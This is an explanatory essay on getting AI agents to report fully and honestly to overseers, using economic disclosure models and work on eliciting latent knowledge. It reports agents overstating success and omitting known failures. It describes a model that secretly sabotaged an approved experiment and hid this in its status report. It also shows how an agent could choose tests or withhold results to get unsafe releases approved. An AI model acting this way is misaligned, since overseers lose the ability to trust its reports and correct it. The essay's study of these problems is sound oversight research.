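# Getting complete and honest reports from AI systems through rewards and penalties

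## What a complete and honest report is, and why an AI might give less

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out a long task on its own. It reads files, runs commands and edits code, then writes a report of what it did. Whoever set the task seldom follows every step and relies largely on that report to decide what to do next. So the agent often has information that its overseer (the person or organisation that relies on the report and designs the agent's reward) needs but doesn't have.

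Economists have studied this problem between people since at least the 1980s, using models of an informed expert and an uninformed decision-maker. AI safety researchers took up their own version in 2021, when Christiano, Cotra and Xu asked in *Eliciting latent knowledge* how to train a model to report what it knows. One type of solution uses incentives. The developer decides in advance which reports to reward during training and which to penalise.

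### A software release with three hidden facts

Suppose an agent reviews a new version of a company's software before release. Its overseer wants to know whether anyone altered the tests (the automatic checks that the code must pass), whether a known security flaw remains, and whether the release may lose customer data. These three yes-or-no questions have eight possible combinations of answers. Each combination is a *world state*, which specifies every fact in question. The agent has read the code and run the tests, but the overseer sees only the test system's passing result and whatever the agent chooses to write.

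A *latent fact* is one that the overseer cannot observe directly. Christiano and his co-authors introduced the idea with a model that predicts what a set of cameras will show. If someone tampers with the cameras, the picture can look fine even though the model's internal state contains information that something has gone wrong. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), Friedl, Ward and colleagues add that whether a fact is latent depends on the overseer. In their example, a drone streams its laser-scanner readings to a human operator. Both receive the same data, but the human cannot read it, and the drone may have a far better estimate of the shape of the object ahead. The same applies to the release. Even if the company gave its overseer the agent's complete log, which is tens of thousands of lines long, the security flaw would still be latent for that overseer.

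Nobody has a settled theory of belief, even for people, so describing what an agent "believes" takes some care. Friedl and colleagues represent an agent's beliefs as a causal model of its surroundings, meaning a map of which facts influence which others and how strongly. For the release, it is enough that something in the agent's processing distinguishes a version with the flaw from one without it, and that the agent could put the difference into words.

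### Four reports on the same release

Suppose someone did alter the tests, the flaw remains, no customer data is at risk, and the agent believes all of this.

If the agent writes that the flaw is gone, its report is false. But suppose an engineer patched the flaw an hour ago and the agent has not noticed. The same statement is now *truthful*, which means only that it matches the facts, and it does so by luck. It is still not *honest*, because an honest agent reports what it believes to be true, and this agent believes the flaw is still there. An overseer who checks the statement against the code will find nothing wrong and may well reward a habit that produces a false report on the next release.

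An honest report can also be false. If an agent wrongly believes that the customer data is safe, it is being honest when it reports that the data is safe. Rewarding honesty gets the overseer the agent's best judgement, which may be poor.

An honest but partial report is harder to catch. The agent writes only that someone altered two tests and that no customer data is at risk. It believes both statements, and both are true. They rule out six of the eight world states, leaving two that differ only in whether the flaw remains. An overseer who takes silence for good news will wrongly conclude that the flaw is gone. The agent's belief that the flaw remains is an *omission*, a belief that bears on the overseer's question but that the agent leaves out of the report.

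*Thinking Is Not Telling* (2026) describes a retail case in which an omission, without any false statement, changed a customer's decision. The customer wanted to return some goods and cancel an item in a pending order, but the shop's system could cancel only the whole order. One agent told the customer this, and the customer dropped the cancellation. Another agent recorded the relevant context in its private reasoning but left the restriction out of its message, and the customer confirmed the cancellation. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) makes the more general point that a language model can steer people's decisions by choosing which true information to reveal, and that this often persuades better than revealing everything or nothing.

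The fourth report states all three facts as the agent believes them to be, and is consistent with only one world state. It is honest, and it is *complete* because it includes everything the agent believes that bears on the overseer's question. Completeness is relative to that question, so the agent need not list every file it opened.

### How a reward for looking successful pays for silence

Developers shape most agents partly through reinforcement learning. The system attempts a task many times, and a grader (a person or another program) gives each attempt a score, called the reward. An algorithm uses these scores to adjust the system's internal numbers so that whatever scored well becomes more likely. This procedure does not require the system to want the reward.

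Suppose a grader sees only the agent's report and the passing test results. It gives 10 points when the release looks ready and 4 points when the report mentions an open security flaw. In some practice releases, the flaw remains and the agent has no time to fix it. Early in training, the agent's reports on these releases vary more or less at random, and say half of them mention the flaw. The average score is then 7. Reports that leave the flaw out score 3 points above average and reports that mention it score 3 points below, so the training algorithm makes leaving it out a little more likely. In the next round, more reports leave it out, and they still score 6 points higher than those that mention it, so the algorithm pushes the agent further in the same direction. After enough rounds, the agent rarely mentions the flaw. The agent didn't need a wish to deceive anyone, a plan, or any stake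 in the release for this to happen.

Developers have a good reason to use rewards like this one, because an agent that repairs the flaw also gets 10 points. But it would get the same 10 points for leaving the flaw and saying nothing about it, which usually takes less work.

The obvious fix would be to have the grader deduct points whenever the flaw is present and the agent keeps quiet. But the flaw is latent for the overseer, and as Friedl and colleagues stress, developers cannot make a training score depend directly on facts they do not observe. (They also prove that no feedback based on behaviour alone can make an honest agent certain, even if every piece of feedback is correct.)

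Scott Emmons has studied how training on human ratings goes wrong. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* (2024), he describes a child who has to clean the house but wants to go out and play, so the child sweeps the dirt under the couch. He calls this inflation, which means making the state of the world appear better than it is. In the release example, the scoring rule takes the place of the child's motive.

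There is some evidence that real graders can be fooled this way. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), Yang, He and colleagues warn that a grader which credits stated success without examining the records rewards the report rather than the work. They cite an earlier project in which developers trained a model to predict the output of software tools. The model learned to insert assurances of success into its predictions, and its scores from an automated judge rose while its accuracy did not. The effect depends on the grader, however. Yang and colleagues also cite a test in which a fixed persuasive text, with no information about the task, won less than 1% of comparisons before a strong automated judge.

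### What agents left out in 2026

Yang and colleagues measured how often coding agents make plainly false or unsupported claims in ordinary work. They sampled conversations between software developers and coding agents and checked 435 of the agents' work reports against the records of what the agents had done. In 162 reports (37%), they found at least one claim that the records contradicted or did not support. An unsupported claim may still be true, so this is not a rate of lying.

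A much smaller set of results suggests that inaccurate reports tend to overstate success. *AgentSWE* (2026), a test of coding agents that build or improve other agents, found nine final reports that the record did not support, and all nine claimed completion. The record contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. One agent left out four regressions (things that had got worse) that it had recorded for the version it delivered. One would expect this pattern if training had rewarded looking successful, but nine cases cannot establish the cause.

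Blatant misreporting may be less common than these numbers imply. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) tested 14 agent set-ups on small coding jobs that each had a tempting shortcut that looked like finished work. In 12 runs, most set-ups never reported the job as done after taking the shortcut, and two did so twice. But these were short jobs with one trap each, while the reports that Yang and colleagues checked came from real projects and could go wrong in many more ways.

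None of these figures measures omission itself. The closest measurement is in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026), which has a set-up similar to the release example. Xu, Zhang and colleagues had agents work through 37 software issues, stopped each session at four checkpoints, and wrote 4,799 questions about what had failed, what risks remained and what the agent had decided. They then compared the answers available from different sources.

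| Who answers the questions | Correct |
|---|---|
| The agent itself, asked directly in a copy of the session | 93.6% |
| Another model reading the full record of the session | 92.7% |
| The same reading model with only the user's instructions and the agent's reports | 52.0% |

In one session, the agent worked out that, for certain kinds of user account, a password change followed by a visit from a second device could cause a server error instead of a normal logout, but its progress reports did not convey this. Even in the 30 sessions where hidden tests confirmed the fix, a reader of the reports scored 34.8 points lower on questions at the last checkpoint than a reader of the full record.

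A report is supposed to be shorter than the work it describes, so some of this gap is harmless. Xu and colleagues tried to find out how much. They had two language models separately mark a sample of the questions as relevant or irrelevant to a supervisor's decisions, and on the questions that both marked relevant the gap was still 36.1 points. (No human supervisor did the marking, which weakens the check somewhat.)

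A more important qualification is that much of the gap comes from facts that the agent mentioned without enough detail to answer the question. Two human annotators attributed 55% and 59% of the gap to such facts. Adding a bare mention of a fact to the reports produced no detectable improvement, but adding the supporting evidence raised accuracy by about 19 points over a bare mention. In the release example, the overseer would not learn from a line about "some work on the tests" that someone had altered them, so it makes sense to count that as an omission too.

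Xu and colleagues measured what reaches the reader, but not why the rest is left out. Either poor judgement about what a supervisor needs or a trained habit of hiding bad news would produce the same gap. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, published on the research blog of the AI company Anthropic, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) describe a case that looks much more like concealment. They placed models in a simulated AI laboratory as research agents with an objection to an experiment that the team had approved. In one run, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly changed the experiment so that it would have no effect. Its status report then listed a clean finish and stable training but omitted the change. In its written reasoning, the model considered whether to mention the change and decided that it had been told only to summarise operations. When the simulated project lead asked directly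 whether the summary was missing any changes, the model admitted what it had done.

Gemini 3.1 Pro acted covertly in 11 of 20 runs of this scenario, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 in 1 of 20. Ten other models never did in 200 runs combined, although most of them sometimes interfered with the experiment and told the team about it. Lynch and colleagues warn against reading these numbers as a ranking, because they had looked for failures and refined the scenario against particular models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro. That model also remarked in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test. The rates are therefore weak evidence about everyday use. But the transcript does show that a frontier model can omit a decisive fact from an otherwise ordinary report and then disclose it as soon as somebody asks the right question.

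### An economist's question

Economics is a natural place to look for help if agents know more than they report and developers control what agents get rewarded for. In an online discussion, an economist new to AI alignment (the field that tries to make AI systems do what their developers intend) asked whether the model in *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) could describe how people might learn from an AI while limiting the risk that it manipulates them. In that model, a biased expert, such as a prosecutor, chooses what evidence a decision-maker, such as a judge, will see.

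The respondent doubted that it was the right framework, and made three claims that between them mark out most of the problem.

One argument concerned refusal to disclose. In the economists' model the expert's interests are given, whereas an AI's developer chooses its reward function. Suppose the possible world states are already listed, and the overseer wants the AI to report which one is actual without holding back an inconvenient part. The respondent argued that penalising the AI very heavily whenever it refuses to tell then looks like a straightforward solution.

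On this view, getting the AI to name the world state truthfully was a much bigger challenge. The economists' model doesn't help with this, because its expert can choose which parts of the truth to reveal but cannot lie.

Finally, the respondent expected that in most cases it would be practically impossible to write down the list of world states, even if each state were simplified. For a narrow question, a world state could include only the considerations that bear on the answer, rather than describe the world atom by atom. If the question is how far Apple's share price will rise next week, those considerations might include how many iPhones the company sold last quarter and how much time people are spending on their Macs. The list grows with the number of considerations, and three yes-or-no facts about a software release already give eight possible world states.

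## Deciding which facts the report must cover

A grader can deduct points for omissions only if it has a list of the facts a report must cover. Suppose an overseer tells two agents to report everything relevant. One leaves out that a security flaw remains, and the other leaves out that it opened 312 files. Unless someone has decided beforehand that the flaw matters and the number of files doesn't, the grader has no more reason to penalise one agent than the other.

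The most thorough list would contain every possible world state, and the agent would give a probability for each. That is manageable for the release, which has eight world states. But each additional yes-or-no fact doubles the number, so *n* facts have 2ⁿ combinations. Ten facts have 1,024, and thirty have over a billion, which would take a person 34 years to read at one per second.

If the agent is certain of all thirty facts, thirty answers are enough to identify the actual world state. When it is unsure, a full account of its beliefs needs a probability for each of the billion possible combinations of answers, and in either case someone still has to think of the thirty facts.

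### Ways to shorten the list

The overseer can start from the decision they have to make, which in the example is whether to release the software today or hold it back. A fact bears on that decision if changing it alone would change what the overseer should do in at least one world state. All three facts about the release pass this test, and the number of files opened fails it. The drawback is that the resulting list suits only one decision. If the flaw also exists in the version customers already use, the company has to decide whether to warn them, and a report written for the release decision may contain nothing about that.

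Coarser answers also help. The number of customers who might lose data could be anything from zero to two million, but the overseer may need to know only whether it is zero, 1 to 99, or at least 100. That leaves three possible answers, but the report no longer distinguishes 100 customers from two million. The coarsest report gives only a recommendation. If any one of the three problems is reason enough to hold the release, then holding it is the right decision in seven of the eight world states, and in those the agent could simply write "hold". This would be enough for today's decision, but the overseer would have handed that decision to the agent and wouldn't know what to repair.

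Asking about each fact separately shortens the report the most, from a billion probabilities to thirty, but it loses information about how the facts are related. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that someone altered the tests and a 50% chance that the flaw remains. If the two are unrelated, the chance that the release has neither problem is 25%. But if someone would have altered the tests if the flaw remained, and only then, the release has either both problems or neither, and the chance of neither is 50%. The agent gives the same two answers in both cases. The overseer can fix this by also asking about the combination they care about, which adds one probability to the report.

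Separate questions also make a missing answer easier to see. In *Hiding a Flaw?*, Farina and Leccese (2025) ran a laboratory experiment with people in which a sender saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and chose whether to show it to a receiver, who then guessed it. Senders earned more from high guesses and receivers from accurate ones. In another version, the sender had two secret numbers and could show both, one or neither. Senders with one number revealed a 1 or a 2 only 16.5% of the time, compared with 33.4% for senders with two. These senders expected receivers to be more suspicious of a hidden number when the other was visible, but receivers' guesses for a hidden number stayed close to 3, the average of all five numbers, in both versions.

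An overseer who skims a report may be just as trusting, so it seems safer to require an answer on every line and give the grader a fixed rule for scoring blanks. The senders were also people who could anticipate suspicion. A trained agent will learn to fill in the blanks only if it loses points for leaving them empty.

Sometimes the overseer cannot list individual facts in advance because they differ from task to task. A shop's customer-service agent, for example, handles a different order each time. The overseer can instead list fixed categories of facts, such as "rules that limit what the customer can do".

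### Five categories for customer service

Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison developed such a set in *Thinking Is Not Telling*, the source of the earlier case of a customer cancelling a whole order by mistake. Information counts towards a category only if it would change or enable the user's next action and the user neither has it nor could infer it. The right-hand column below applies the categories to the software release.

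| Category | What the agent discloses | Example for the release |
|---|---|---|
| State correction | Something the user has said is wrong | The overseer wrote that the tests are unchanged, but someone altered two |
| Option | The choices open to the user | Release now, wait, or release without the affected feature |
| Constraint | A rule or limit that the user probably doesn't know | Company policy forbids a release with a flaw this serious |
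| Consequence | What will follow from the decision | The update will erase some customers' saved files for good |
| Proactive retrieval | Useful information that the agent looked up unasked | The same flaw caused a breach at another company |

The researchers used a language model, GPT-4.1, to decide whether a message covered a category, and did not show it the agent's private reasoning. GPT-4.1 had to copy the exact words that disclosed the information before it could mark the category as present. If it found no such words, it had to mark the category as absent, even if a reader could have inferred the information.

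The quotation rule made the grading more consistent. The researchers had GPT-4.1 grade the same messages twice and measured how much the two rounds agreed beyond chance, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. For constraints, agreement was 0.71 without the rule and 0.87 with it. But this only compares the grader with itself, and a grader can make the same mistake twice. A quotation also proves only that the words are in the message, so a false statement can still earn credit.

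Grading by these categories is less precise than grading against a list of facts, because a message that mentions one constraint and leaves out a more important one gets the same mark as a message that mentions both.

The researchers tested whether private thinking leads agents to tell users more, using GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-V3.1 on simulated retail, airline and phone tasks. Each model did the tasks both normally and with an enforced "think" step before every action, in which it wrote a note that it could read later but the user could not. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

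When the researchers enforced private thinking, the rate at which GPT-4.1 succeeded twice in a row on retail tasks fell from 63.48% to 52.46%. This rate fell in 10 of the 15 combinations of model and task type and rose in the other five, including GPT-4.1 on airline tasks, where it went from 31.33% to 40.67%. Increasing the amount of thinking did not reliably lead to longer messages to the user, and in several settings the messages got shorter.

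The extra thinking could have lowered the success rate for reasons other than users lacking information, so the researchers examined 214 pairs of runs by GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1. Each pair consisted of a failed run with enforced thinking and a successful run of the same task without it. In the failed run, they found the user's last decision before the agent first changed the shop's or airline's records. They rewrote the agent's message at that point to include what the successful agent had disclosed and the failed one had not, then let the conversation continue. For comparison, they also tried other additions to the same message.

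| Addition to the agent's message | First change to the records corrected | Whole task rescued |
|---|---|---|
| More words, but no new information | 6.08% | 19.00% |
| The agent's own private notes from the failed run | 6.50% | 15.42% |
| The missing facts from the successful run | 11.74% | 20.25% |
| Private notes from a successful run with enforced thinking | 16.35% | 25.55% |

Adding the missing facts corrected the agent's first action almost twice as often as adding extra words did, so omissions seem to have caused some of the failures. They probably did not cause most of them, because the first action stayed wrong in nearly nine cases out of ten. The effect on success at the whole task was too small to distinguish from noise. For DeepSeek-V3.1 on retail tasks, extra words did better, turning 25.93% of failed runs into successes, compared with 11.64% for the missing facts.

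Adding the agent's own notes from the failed run had about the same effect as adding polite filler. An overseer who responds to omissions by demanding longer reports or the agent's complete notes may therefore gain very little. Which facts the report includes matters more. In this experiment, the missing information was most often a state correction or a constraint and least often an option. For the release, that suggests putting anything that contradicts what the overseer currently believes near the top of the list.

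The researchers also tried telling the agents to disclose as much as possible about the state of the records and any upcoming changes. With enforced thinking, this raised GPT-4o's success rate on a single attempt from 52.32% to 57.58%, almost the 57.78% it achieved without enforced thinking or the extra instruction. DeepSeek-V3.1 went from 59.19% to 62.63%. Such an instruction takes little effort to add, so it makes sense to try it before any training. However, these figures measure task completion, and an agent can complete a task while leaving out a good deal.

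### A list for the software release

For the release, the overseer might settle on these questions:

1. Since the last release, has anyone changed, removed or switched off a test? If so, which tests, and what did they check?
2. Does the known security flaw remain in this version?
3. Could this version lose customer data, and if so, for fewer than 100 customers or for 100 or more?
4. If anyone changed a test, did that test check for the flaw or for data loss?

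The last question restores the connection between facts, which is lost when the overseer asks about each one separately. The overseer can also ask for a line from the code or the log to support each answer, because a bare mention helped readers so little in the study by Xu and colleagues.

Each question should also allow the answer "not checked". Otherwise, an agent that never looked for the flaw has to guess or leave a blank. For three yes-or-no facts, the extra option raises the number of possible combinations of answers from 8 to 27, but the agent still answers only three questions.

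Suppose the new version contains an error-recording tool that sends every customer's email address to an outside company. Nobody has touched the tests, the known flaw is gone, and no data has been lost, because the tool only copies the addresses. The agent can answer all four questions honestly, support every answer with evidence and earn full marks, and the overseer will still release software that they would have held back if they had known about the leak. The overseer could add a question about leaks next time, but the next release may have a different kind of problem.

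The usual remedy is an open field, such as "Is there anything else that would change the decision to release?" The leak belongs there. But the open field is much harder to grade than the rest of the list, because an empty field looks the same whether the agent knows of nothing else or is withholding something. The grader can tell the difference only if it learns about the leak another way. Agents may also learn to fill the field with trivia to be safe. Still, the overseer can improve the list over time by turning anything important that appears in the open field into a question for later releases.

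### When the overseer does not know what to ask

Economists say that someone is *unaware* of a possibility if they have never thought of it, which is different from wondering about it and not knowing the answer. The overseer is unaware of the leak in this sense.

The difference matters because of a well-known argument that people can infer bad news from silence. Suppose a seller knows how good a product is and may stay silent about it but cannot lie. Sellers of the best products will disclose their quality. Buyers can then infer that a silent seller doesn't have the best product, so sellers of the next-best products gain by disclosing too, and so on until only sellers of the worst products have nothing to gain from disclosing. Economists call this *unravelling*. If it worked for AI reports, the overseer could treat every silence as bad news, and an agent would gain nothing by staying silent.

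Heifetz, Meier and Schipper showed in *Prudent Rationalizability in Generalized Extensive-Form Games with Unawareness* (2021) that unravelling can fail when the buyer is unaware of something. In a simple example from *Dynamic Awareness* (2020), a buyer who doesn't know that a rating system exists learns nothing from a missing rating, so sellers with below-average ratings prefer not to mention their rating.

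Li and Schipper (2017) give a numerical example of the problem in an early draft of *Disclosure under Unawareness*. A seller has a product of low or high quality, which may have a special feature. The feature makes a high-quality product more useful and a low-quality product less useful. The seller earns $4 for each unit sold, and the buyer's best purchase depends on both the quality and whether the product has the feature.

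| Product | Units bought if the buyer knows everything | Units bought if the buyer knows the quality but has never heard of the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Low quality, with the feature | 1 | 2 |
| Low quality, without it | 2 | 2 |
| High quality, without it | 3 | 3 |
| High quality, with the feature | 4 | 3 |

With an unaware buyer, the seller of a low-quality product with the feature earns $8 by keeping quiet about it and $4 by mentioning it. The seller of a high-quality product with the feature earns $12 by keeping quiet and $16 by mentioning it. So an unaware buyer hears about the feature only when it is good news. If the seller of a low-quality product didn't mention the feature, a buyer who knows that such a feature might exist would assume the worst and buy one unit, so the seller would gain nothing by keeping quiet.

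The experimental support for this theory is limited. Li and Schipper had participants play 15 rounds in which only quality varied, then introduced the feature in the sixteenth, either to both players or to the seller alone. In the early draft, unravelling was less frequent when buyers were unaware, but the difference was only marginally significant. The results in the 2025 version of *Disclosure under Unawareness* matched the prediction, but Li and Schipper traced them to buyers who became confused when sellers naively brought up the unfamiliar feature. Deliberate silence by the sellers does not seem to have been the main cause.

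A similar asymmetry appears in contracts. In *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025), Francetich and Schipper modelled a buyer who orders goods from a contractor without having thought of all the contractor's possible costs. If the buyer has overlooked only high costs, every contractor with such costs has a reason to mention them, because otherwise the contract won't be worth taking. If the buyer has overlooked only low costs, no contractor mentions them. Similarly, an agent that training has rewarded for looking successful might mention an unlisted obstacle that excuses a poor result but omit an unlisted leak that undermines a good one.

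Economists have also looked for ways to elicit facts that nobody thought to put in the contract, and Francetich and Schipper describe several. Herweg and Schmidt (2020) studied a seller who may know of flaws in a buyer's design, and proposed a two-stage procedure with a neutral arbitrator that works without any advance description of the flaws. Piermont (2024) had a decision-maker offer an expert a new contract each time the expert revealed a new possibility. Pram and Schipper (2025) used a mediator who collects the possibilities each participant knows about, shares them with everyone and lets the participants expand their reports until nobody has anything to add.

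The overseer could borrow from all of these. The reward could include a bonus for any unlisted fact that would have changed the decision, if someone can confirm the fact once the agent has named it. This rule would cover the email leak even though nobody thought of leaks when writing it. The overseer could also have several agents review the release, combine everything they mention into a longer list, and then question each agent again using that list.

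Both ideas have weak points. Herweg and Schmidt's procedure depends on verifying a flaw afterwards, and Francetich and Schipper cite evidence that parties to real contracts often disagree at that stage. It is easy to confirm an email address on an outside server, but not a design flaw that may cause trouble in two years. Several copies of the same model may also all overlook the same thing, or have learned not to report it.

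### When a listed question has no clear answer

A question on the list can still fail, because the agent's concepts may not match the overseer's. AI safety researchers call this an *ontology mismatch*. An ontology is the set of things and properties that a model of the world is built from. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which published *Eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK), describes the problem in *Prizes for ELK proposals* (2022). In its description, the AI and the human each have a model of the same reality, and there is some correct way to translate between the two models, but nobody knows what it is.

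Translating an AI's concepts into human ones is sometimes easy. An AI that tracks what is at every point in space can work out whether a diamond is in a vault by checking the points inside the vault. But Christiano and colleagues warn that the most accurate model of the world may contain nothing that corresponds to a familiar human concept. They think the textbook mismatch, in which humans think about solid objects and the AI about atoms, is a useful picture but not very likely. They worry more about AI systems whose internal concepts are so messy that people would not recognise them as concepts.

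Christiano and colleagues give an example of how an honest answer can mislead. Suppose the overseers believe that miasma, a kind of bad air, causes flu, while the AI's model of the world contains viruses. Ten people fall ill after a party, and the overseers ask whether miasma was present. If the AI answers no because miasma does not exist, the overseers will conclude that nobody caught anything there. If it answers yes, it endorses a false theory. Christiano and colleagues would prefer a yes in this case, and a no if a poisoner had made the guests ill, but they concede that the concept of miasma is too vague to settle the matter.

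The same thing can happen with the release, for a more ordinary reason. Suppose the company has no fixed set of tests, and a program writes new ones every night from a description of what the software should do. Someone has reworded the description, and the latest tests no longer check whether the login page is secure. If asked whether anyone has changed a test, one could defensibly answer "no", because nobody edited one, or "yes", because none of yesterday's tests still exists. Both answers are defensible because the question applies to lasting tests, and the company has none.

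Christiano and colleagues suggest asking about causes instead. If an AI assembles a strawberry atom by atom, it may be unclear whether the result is really a strawberry, but it is clear that it did not grow on a strawberry plant. Similarly, the overseer can ask why the tests pass. Either the code does what the company wanted to check or the checks have become weaker, and the agent can say which, however "test" is defined. The list could also allow the answer "this question does not fit the case", as long as the agent has to explain why. Otherwise, the agent could easily use that answer to avoid inconvenient questions.

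*Eliciting latent knowledge* deliberately sets aside much of this problem. It focuses on questions that people already understand and that have an unambiguous answer for anyone who knows what is going on. Christiano and colleagues accept that an AI might then not report important events that humans have no concepts for. They hope that clear answers to ordinary questions, such as whether people are alive and well, would keep people safe while they learn to ask better questions.

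In the online discussion of ARC's announcement of the report, Charlie Steiner questioned whether ordinary concepts are that dependable. What counts as "the same diamond" depends partly on how people think about diamonds, so a system under pressure to score well might find the odd cases where the concept fails. He did not object to relying on human judgement where people are known to be competent, but he worried about the habit of assuming competence everywhere until something goes wrong.

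For software reviews in 2026, ontology mismatch is probably a smaller problem than forgetting to ask a question. Tests, flaws and data loss are human concepts, and language models learn them from what people write. The coding agents that Xu and colleagues questioned directly would have been very unlikely to answer so well without these concepts. But Christiano and colleagues were thinking mainly of more capable systems, which they thought might become harder to understand as they surpassed people. In that case, even a carefully written list could contain questions with no clear answer.

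## Who commits to what before the report is made

A good list of questions doesn't determine how the agent will answer them. Economic models of disclosure make very different predictions depending on who has to fix a rule in advance. The informed party might have to follow a rule for what it will reveal, such as "I will report every test result, good or bad", or the overseer might have to follow a rule for how they will reward reports, such as "a report of an open flaw earns 8 points even if it delays the release". Economists call it *precommitment* when someone fixes such a rule before knowing the facts and has to keep to it afterwards.

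### A prosecutor who must report everything he finds

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, the informed party commits in advance and the decision-maker doesn't. Their example has a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, so she convicts whenever the chance of guilt is at least 50%. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, such as which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order. The judge sees what he chose, and the law makes him report the full result truthfully, but he can choose an investigation that leaves some doubt.

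Suppose a judge faces 100 defendants, 30 of whom are guilty. Without an investigation, she acquits them all. If the investigation always uncovers the truth, she convicts 30. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that points to guilt for all 30 guilty defendants and for 30 of the 70 innocent ones.

| Result of the investigation | Guilty | Innocent | Chance of guilt | Judge's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
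| Points to guilt | 30 | 30 | 50% | Convicts all 60 |
| Points to innocence | 0 | 40 | 0% | Acquits all 40 |

The judge knows that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions, and she still convicts 60% of defendants. She decides 70% of cases correctly, the same share as if she had acquitted everyone without hearing any evidence, so only the prosecutor benefits from the investigation.

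An agent that chooses its own tests could get unsafe versions released even while reporting every result truthfully. Suppose 30% of new versions are safe, the overseer releases any version that is at least 50% likely to be safe, and the agent earns a reward for every release. The agent could pick tests that all the safe versions and three in seven of the unsafe ones pass. Out of 100 versions, 30 safe and 30 unsafe ones would then pass, and the overseer would release all 60. So it matters who picks the tests, as well as whether the agent reports the results.

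The judge would acquit at 30% anyway, so the prosecutor loses nothing by letting her belief fall to 0% in some cases, which lets him raise it to 50% in others and gain convictions. The only limit on him is that her beliefs must still average out to the 30% she started with, as they do when 40% of cases end at 0% and 60% at 50%.

How much a sender reveals under this limit depends on how its payoff varies with the reader's belief. Let *b* be the probability the overseer gives to the release being safe, starting at 0.3, and suppose the agent's payoff is *b*². If the agent reveals nothing, *b* stays at 0.3 and the payoff is 0.09. If it reveals everything, *b* goes to 1 in 30% of cases and to 0 in the rest, for an average payoff of 0.3. Because *b*² is *convex* (its graph curves upwards), spreading out the overseer's beliefs always raises the average payoff, so the agent does best by revealing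 everything. If the payoff is instead √*b*, which is *concave* (its graph flattens out), the agent gets about 0.55 by revealing nothing and still averages 0.3 by revealing everything, so it reveals nothing. The prosecutor's payoff is neither convex nor concave, since it jumps from 0 to 1 when the judge's belief reaches 50%, and he reveals part of the truth.

Giving the agent a convex reward works only if the agent has to choose its rule for disclosing before it knows the facts. Once the agent knows that the flaw remains, it earns more from a higher *b* under either formula, so it does better by keeping quiet.

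Kamenica and Gentzkow defend their assumption of precommitment with real cases. American prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the accused. Medical journals require researchers to register a randomised trial before enrolling anyone. Schools commit to coarse grades that hide differences between students. The closest equivalent for a software agent is probably a test system that automatically sends every result to the overseer.

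### Senders who hide results or lie about them

Precommitment often covers only some of the evidence. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) gives the example of drug companies, which register some trials in advance but can run others after approval and delay or conceal the findings. According to a count the paper cites, sponsors met the one-year limit for only 40.9% of the trials whose results they had to submit to the American drug regulator in 2018 and 2019.

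In their model, the sender commits to one public test, then may run more tests in private and disclose only the results it likes. We can apply their numerical example to the release, with the agent as the sender. The overseer holds back a version if its chance of being safe is below one-third, releases it to a few customers if the chance is between one-third and two-thirds, and otherwise releases it to everyone. The agent earns 0 points if the version is held back, 2 for a limited release and 3 for a full release. Suppose the public test leaves the chance at 50%, enough for a limited release. The agent can now run a decisive test in private. If the version is safe, the agent reveals the result and gets the full release. If not, it says nothing and hopes to keep the limited one.

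An overseer who suspects this will read silence as a bad sign. Suppose the overseer thinks there is a 60% chance that the agent was able to run a decisive test. Out of 100 versions, 50 are safe, and the agent proves that 30 of them are. It stays silent about the other 20 and about all 50 unsafe ones. After silence, the chance that the version is safe is 20 in 70, or 29%, and the overseer holds the release. The overseer does the same when the agent had no further tests to run and hid nothing.

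Dai and colleagues show that this damage comes from the overseer's uncertainty about how many tests the agent could run. If the overseer knows the maximum number, the agent can run exactly that many, including useless ones, and disclose them all to prove that it is hiding nothing. Even if the overseer is uncertain, the problem arises only if the agent could still gain from further selective disclosure after its best public test. The prosecutor couldn't, because the judge already convicts when she thinks the probability of guilt is 50%, and nothing will change her mind when she thinks it is 0%.

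Arieli and Stewart (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, drop the public test. Their sender runs every test in private and chooses which results to show, yet it can do as well as a fully committed sender. In their example, half of all products are good, and a buyer adopts a product if it is at least 75% likely to be good. A fully committed seller could get two-thirds of products adopted.

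Now suppose the seller can always run one test, and after each test has a 50% chance of being able to run another. Good products always pass the test, and bad products pass 20% of the time. The seller tests as often as it can and shows the buyer a single pass if it gets one. A buyer who took that pass at face value would think the product 83% likely to be good. But repeated testing gives a third of bad products a pass, so a buyer who understands what the seller is doing lowers the estimate to 75%, and adopts the product. Out of every 100 products, the buyer therefore adopts 50 good ones and about 17 bad ones, or two-thirds in all.

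This result requires a sender who can always run at least one test and a reader who can respond to unexpected disclosures in a way the sender dislikes. It describes one stable pattern of behaviour, and there may be many others. The main version also lets the reader draw any conclusion from an unexpected disclosure, whereas Dai and colleagues restrict those conclusions. The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because when Arieli and Stewart add a milder restriction, their result still holds under a certain condition. If the sender wants the same thing whatever the facts are, that condition is equivalent to the one Dai and colleagues found.

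Neither outcome helps the overseer much, since a fully committed sender can leave the reader no better off than with no evidence, as in the judge's case. The overseer gains more by limiting the agent's ability to choose tests and hide them. A company can specify some of the tests itself and have its software count every run, so the agent cannot make ten attempts and report only the one that passed.

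These senders can hide a result but cannot forge one, whereas a language model can write "all tests passed" whatever happened. *Information Design in Cheap Talk* (Lyu and Suen, 2022) studies a sender who commits publicly to an inquiry but sees the outcome privately and may lie about it. If the sender wants the same thing regardless of the facts, it gains nothing by committing to the inquiry. A prosecutor in this position would claim that every investigation pointed to guilt, so the judge would ignore him and his 60 convictions would fall to zero.

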